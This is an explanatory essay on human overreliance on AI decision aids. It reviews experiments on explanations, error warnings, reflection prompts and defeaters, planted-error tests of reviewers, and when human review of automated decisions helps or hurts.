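An AI's explanation of its answer can expose a mistake or make it more convincing. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) predicted that explanations would help only when they made checking the answer much easier than doing the task alone. They tested this with mazes because they could make a maze harder by making it bigger.

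Participants had to say which of four exits was the real one. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong.

In the first study, with 340 people, the line reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Someone can solve a small maze about as fast as they can check the line, but in a large maze, following the line until it hits a wall is far quicker than finding the way out.

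The second study replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but people who received them followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people who got no explanation. In a small third study, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. The result shows that people will reject advice when its error is obvious. The color change is less useful as a design, because software that can detect a wall crossing could choose another route.

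Raising the reward helped too. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Few real decisions have anything as clear as a wall. In a housing office, the nearest equivalent might be a list of the payslips the software used and the amount it read from each, which a caseworker could compare with the file in a minute. A message that the applicant has an "unstable income" also explains the score, but checking it would take almost as long as assessing the application from scratch.

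In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that are harder to verify. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's recommendation. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

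Even though all participants made a decision before seeing the AI's advice, the advice did more harm than good. On average, they gave up one correct answer to follow a wrong recommendation and corrected 0.6 wrong answers by following a right one.

Matschak and colleagues then examined how transparent people found the AI. Considered by itself, greater perceived transparency went with fewer changes from right to wrong (a standardised effect of −0.255). But people who found the AI transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs went with more such changes (0.211 and 0.217). The total is

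−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

so on balance, people who found the AI more transparent gave up more correct answers. They also corrected more wrong ones, by almost the same amount (0.174). Transparency seems to have made people follow the AI more often without making them better at judging when to.

The study by Matschak and colleagues is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. They randomly assigned the explanations, but not people's beliefs about how transparent, competent or responsible the AI was. They measured those beliefs after the task, so following the AI may have influenced the ratings. Receiving an explanation was only weakly correlated with giving up correct answers (0.105), which could be due to chance in a group of this size.

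Romeo and Conti reviewed studies with a total of 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff who know little about AI.

Romeo and Conti also report that people defer less when they put more effort into verification, and recommend explanations that encourage independent checks. This is compatible with the maze studies, in which people deferred less when checking was easier, because the effort a person chooses to make is different from the effort a check requires. Employers should want staff to check more, and can encourage this by making each check easier.

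### Warnings about errors and notices of responsibility

Telling people that a system makes mistakes takes almost no effort. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared such a warning with a notice about responsibility in a simulated hiring task. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs.

For each job, the researchers planted three errors in the dashboard's ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening the pages about the applicants' backgrounds.

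One group received basic instructions. A second group also learned how the AI worked, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group learned that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

For the first job, the group that was warned about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages with details of the applicants' backgrounds, compared with 8.3 for the group with basic instructions. The responsibility group opened 10.5, which was not significantly more than the group with basic instructions, even though the notice had made its readers feel more responsible.

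The warning did not improve the choices. For the first job, the warned group picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants and the group with basic instructions picked 4.10, a difference that could be due to chance. For the second job, the figures were 4.39 and 4.46. Participants who opened more pages tended to choose better, but this may be because careful people both read more and judge better.

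One reason may be that the warned group did much of its extra checking in the wrong place. For the second job, the groups differed significantly only in how much they read of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which contained none of the planted errors. There was also little room for improvement, because even the group with basic instructions chose more than four of the best five. The warning did lead participants to rate their own decisions more highly, although it didn't clearly make those decisions more accurate.

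It is harder to explain why the responsibility notice failed, since holding students accountable for accuracy reduced their errors in Skitka's experiments. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people decide better when they are held accountable for how they reach a decision than for its outcome. If so, employers would do better to ask recruiters which certificates they checked than to remind them that they are responsible for the hire.

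Kupfer and colleagues also tested whether people check more when the dashboard gives separate ratings for education, abilities and personality instead of one overall score. With separate ratings, people spent longer on the first page, but they did not examine the applicants more thoroughly or choose better ones.

### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend both reflection machines, which interrupt people with questions, and defeaters, which give a specific reason for doubt. A reflection machine might ask a doctor why the software suggested a diagnosis, point out that the patient is unusual, or ask about a less likely illness. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data behind the recommendation, such as a blurred scan. A rebutting defeater gives evidence against the recommendation itself, such as a blood test that fits a different illness.

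Their article is a philosophical argument with no experiment. They cite early work on reflection machines in medicine and public safety, and a study that tried prompts to reflect on puzzles like the bat and ball. Tests of similar interfaces give mixed results. The "what if" questions in Ghosh's experiment resemble a reflection machine, and people who answered them were no better at spotting errors than people who were asked none. The line that turned blue after crossing a wall works much like a defeater, and it eliminated over-reliance in the small group that used it. Liu and Gao had some success with a comparable method on language models, showing the models which of their own notes had failed a separate check.

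The difference is plausible, because a defeater shows people where to look, while an open question leaves them to find the problem. But a defeater needs a source of contrary evidence, and if that source is reliable, the developer could often use it to improve the original recommendation. Defeaters make the most sense when the evidence conflicts and the software has no good way to resolve the conflict, as when a scan suggests one illness and a blood test suggests another.

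A reflection machine can also mislead people. A doctor who reads "Have you considered pneumonia?" may well take it as advice, although Jovchevski and colleagues consider this risk small because the machine displays questions rather than statements of fact. If it displays questions for only some cases, the lack of a question in the others can seem reassuring, as the lack of a mark on a mammogram does.

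Jovchevski and colleagues also acknowledge that neither method suits decisions that people must make within seconds. They add that staff may learn to answer the questions mechanically, and that too many defeaters could overload staff or lead them to ignore all of them. To prevent mechanical answers, they suggest unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the person has written. That might work, but a caseworker with sixty files would soon spend more time answering questions than assessing applicants.

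### Planted errors

Re-examining a reviewer's overrides shows whether they were right, but not how many errors the reviewer missed. To measure that, an organisation can put known errors among the real cases and count how many its reviewers catch.

Airport security has long tested screeners by using software to add the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener then sees a message that it was a test, whether or not they responded. A benefits agency could do the same with fictitious applications, giving them wrong scores that appear to come from its software. A company could have a coding agent ask permission to delete an important database, in a copy of the system where approving the request does no damage.

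Small tests give imprecise results. If a reviewer catches 15 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%. The reviewer in the first example had to catch more than 49% to be useful, so this test would be enough to show that they fall short. If the same reviewer wrongly overturned only 0.5% of correct decisions, they would need to catch just 24.5%. That is inside the interval, so 50 planted errors would be too few to tell whether they are useful.

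If one file in every 100 contains a planted error, a reviewer who handles 40 files a day would need 125 working days to see even 50 of these errors. An agency could plant more, but then errors would be more common than in normal work, and reviewers might look harder. It could also combine the results of several reviewers, which would give a better estimate for the office but hide the differences between them.

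Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. A fictitious applicant may have no earlier correspondence, or a phone number that nobody answers. Reviewers who look for such signs will catch most of the planted errors without catching more of the real ones. Tests made from altered copies of real, closed cases would be harder to spot.

Even a perfectly disguised test may not resemble the errors that matter, because an agency can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, such as a wrong income or a missing child. If the software has started to misread a new type of payslip and nobody has noticed, no planted error will test whether staff catch that mistake. The catch rate for planted errors therefore probably overstates how often staff catch unfamiliar ones. The agency can add new kinds of error to its tests, but only after discovering them.

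Planted errors may also make people more careful. Manzey's students supervised their aid better after they had seen it fail, and a reviewer who meets a wrong decision every few days has a reason to keep reading. If so, an agency that stops testing its staff cannot assume that they will keep catching as many errors as they did during the tests.

An agency that tests reviewers with planted errors must remove every planted case before anyone acts on it. If managers punish reviewers for missing these errors, reviewers may protect themselves by overturning more decisions, including correct ones. It would be safer to judge reviewers on both their catch rate and their wrongful overrides.

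### Limiting the workload and choosing the cases

If a proper check takes six minutes, one person can do 70 in a seven-hour day. An office that gives that person 200 files a day has in effect decided either that most will get no proper check or that each will get about two minutes. Adding a forcing step or a better explanation doesn't give the person more time.

There is little direct evidence that limiting workload reduces over-reliance. Time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger but no more common, and it did not make Shaw and Nave's participants follow a chatbot's wrong answers more often. But Romeo and Conti summarise earlier reviews that found people verify less when overloaded. Limiting the number of files gives people time to work carefully, but they may spend it on something else.

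An office can also have people review only the cases the system is uncertain about. In the first example, suppose the software flags 100 of its 1,000 decisions as doubtful, and these contain 12 of the 20 errors. The original reviewer would catch 3.6 of the 12 and wrongly overturn about 0.9 of the 88 correct decisions. Errors would fall from 20 to 17.3, whereas reviewing everything raised them to 23.8. If more time per file let the reviewer catch 60% of the flagged errors, about 13.7 errors would remain in total.

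Reviewing only the flagged decisions works because 12% of them are wrong, well above the 3.2% error rate at which the reviewer starts to help. Only 0.9% of the other 900 are wrong, so reviewing them would add more errors than it removed.

The benefit depends on whether the software is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. If it flagged cases at random, the 100 flagged decisions would contain only two errors. The flagged cases may also be hard for people. A reviewer who wrongly overturned 5% of the 88 correct decisions among them would add 4.4 errors, more than the 3.6 caught.

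Showing people when a system is uncertain does less to prevent over-reliance than changing who handles the case. In the meal experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation. The best real-world test of sending cases to different reviewers is the Swedish breast screening trial, where only the highest-scoring mammograms got a second reader, although other features of the AI also contributed to the trial's good results.

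Selective referral doesn't catch errors in decisions the software is confident about, because nobody reviews them. In the example, eight of these 900 decisions are wrong. The office could check a random sample, but a sample of 50 would include an error less than half the time, so the office would need to combine samples over many months. Appeals would reveal some of the errors that the samples missed.

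### Removing a reviewer who adds nothing

Without its reviewer, the organisation in the first example would make 20 errors per 1,000 decisions instead of 24, and would save a salary. Before removing anyone, it should check whether its own reviewers are like that one, and the easiest way is to look at their overrides. That reviewer overturns about 16 decisions in every 1,000 and is right about six of them. Sixteen overrides are too few to be sure that most are wrong. About 6,300 decisions would produce 100 overrides. If 38 of those were right, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct overrides would run from about 29% to 48%, which is below half.

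The expert who re-examines these cases shouldn't know which answer came from the software and which from the reviewer. Otherwise the expert may favour one of them, repeating the bias the test was meant to detect. Some errors are also discovered only later, as interval cancers are, so the organisation may have to wait to count them.

Even a reviewer who fails this test may be worth keeping. One of the six errors caught might have led to someone losing their home, while most of the ten the reviewer added might be minor and easy to reverse. A reviewer can also handle applicants who bring new evidence, without reconsidering every other case. The law may also require human oversight regardless of the results, as Article 14 does for high-risk systems. An employer in that position would have to improve the review or refer cases more selectively.

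An organisation that removes its reviewers still needs people to watch the system as a whole. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as distinct from correcting single outputs as they appear. These people look at results across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. They might notice, for example, that refusals have doubled since an update. They would also need to keep estimating the error rate, because if it rose above 3.2%, even the reviewer in the first example would be worth bringing back.
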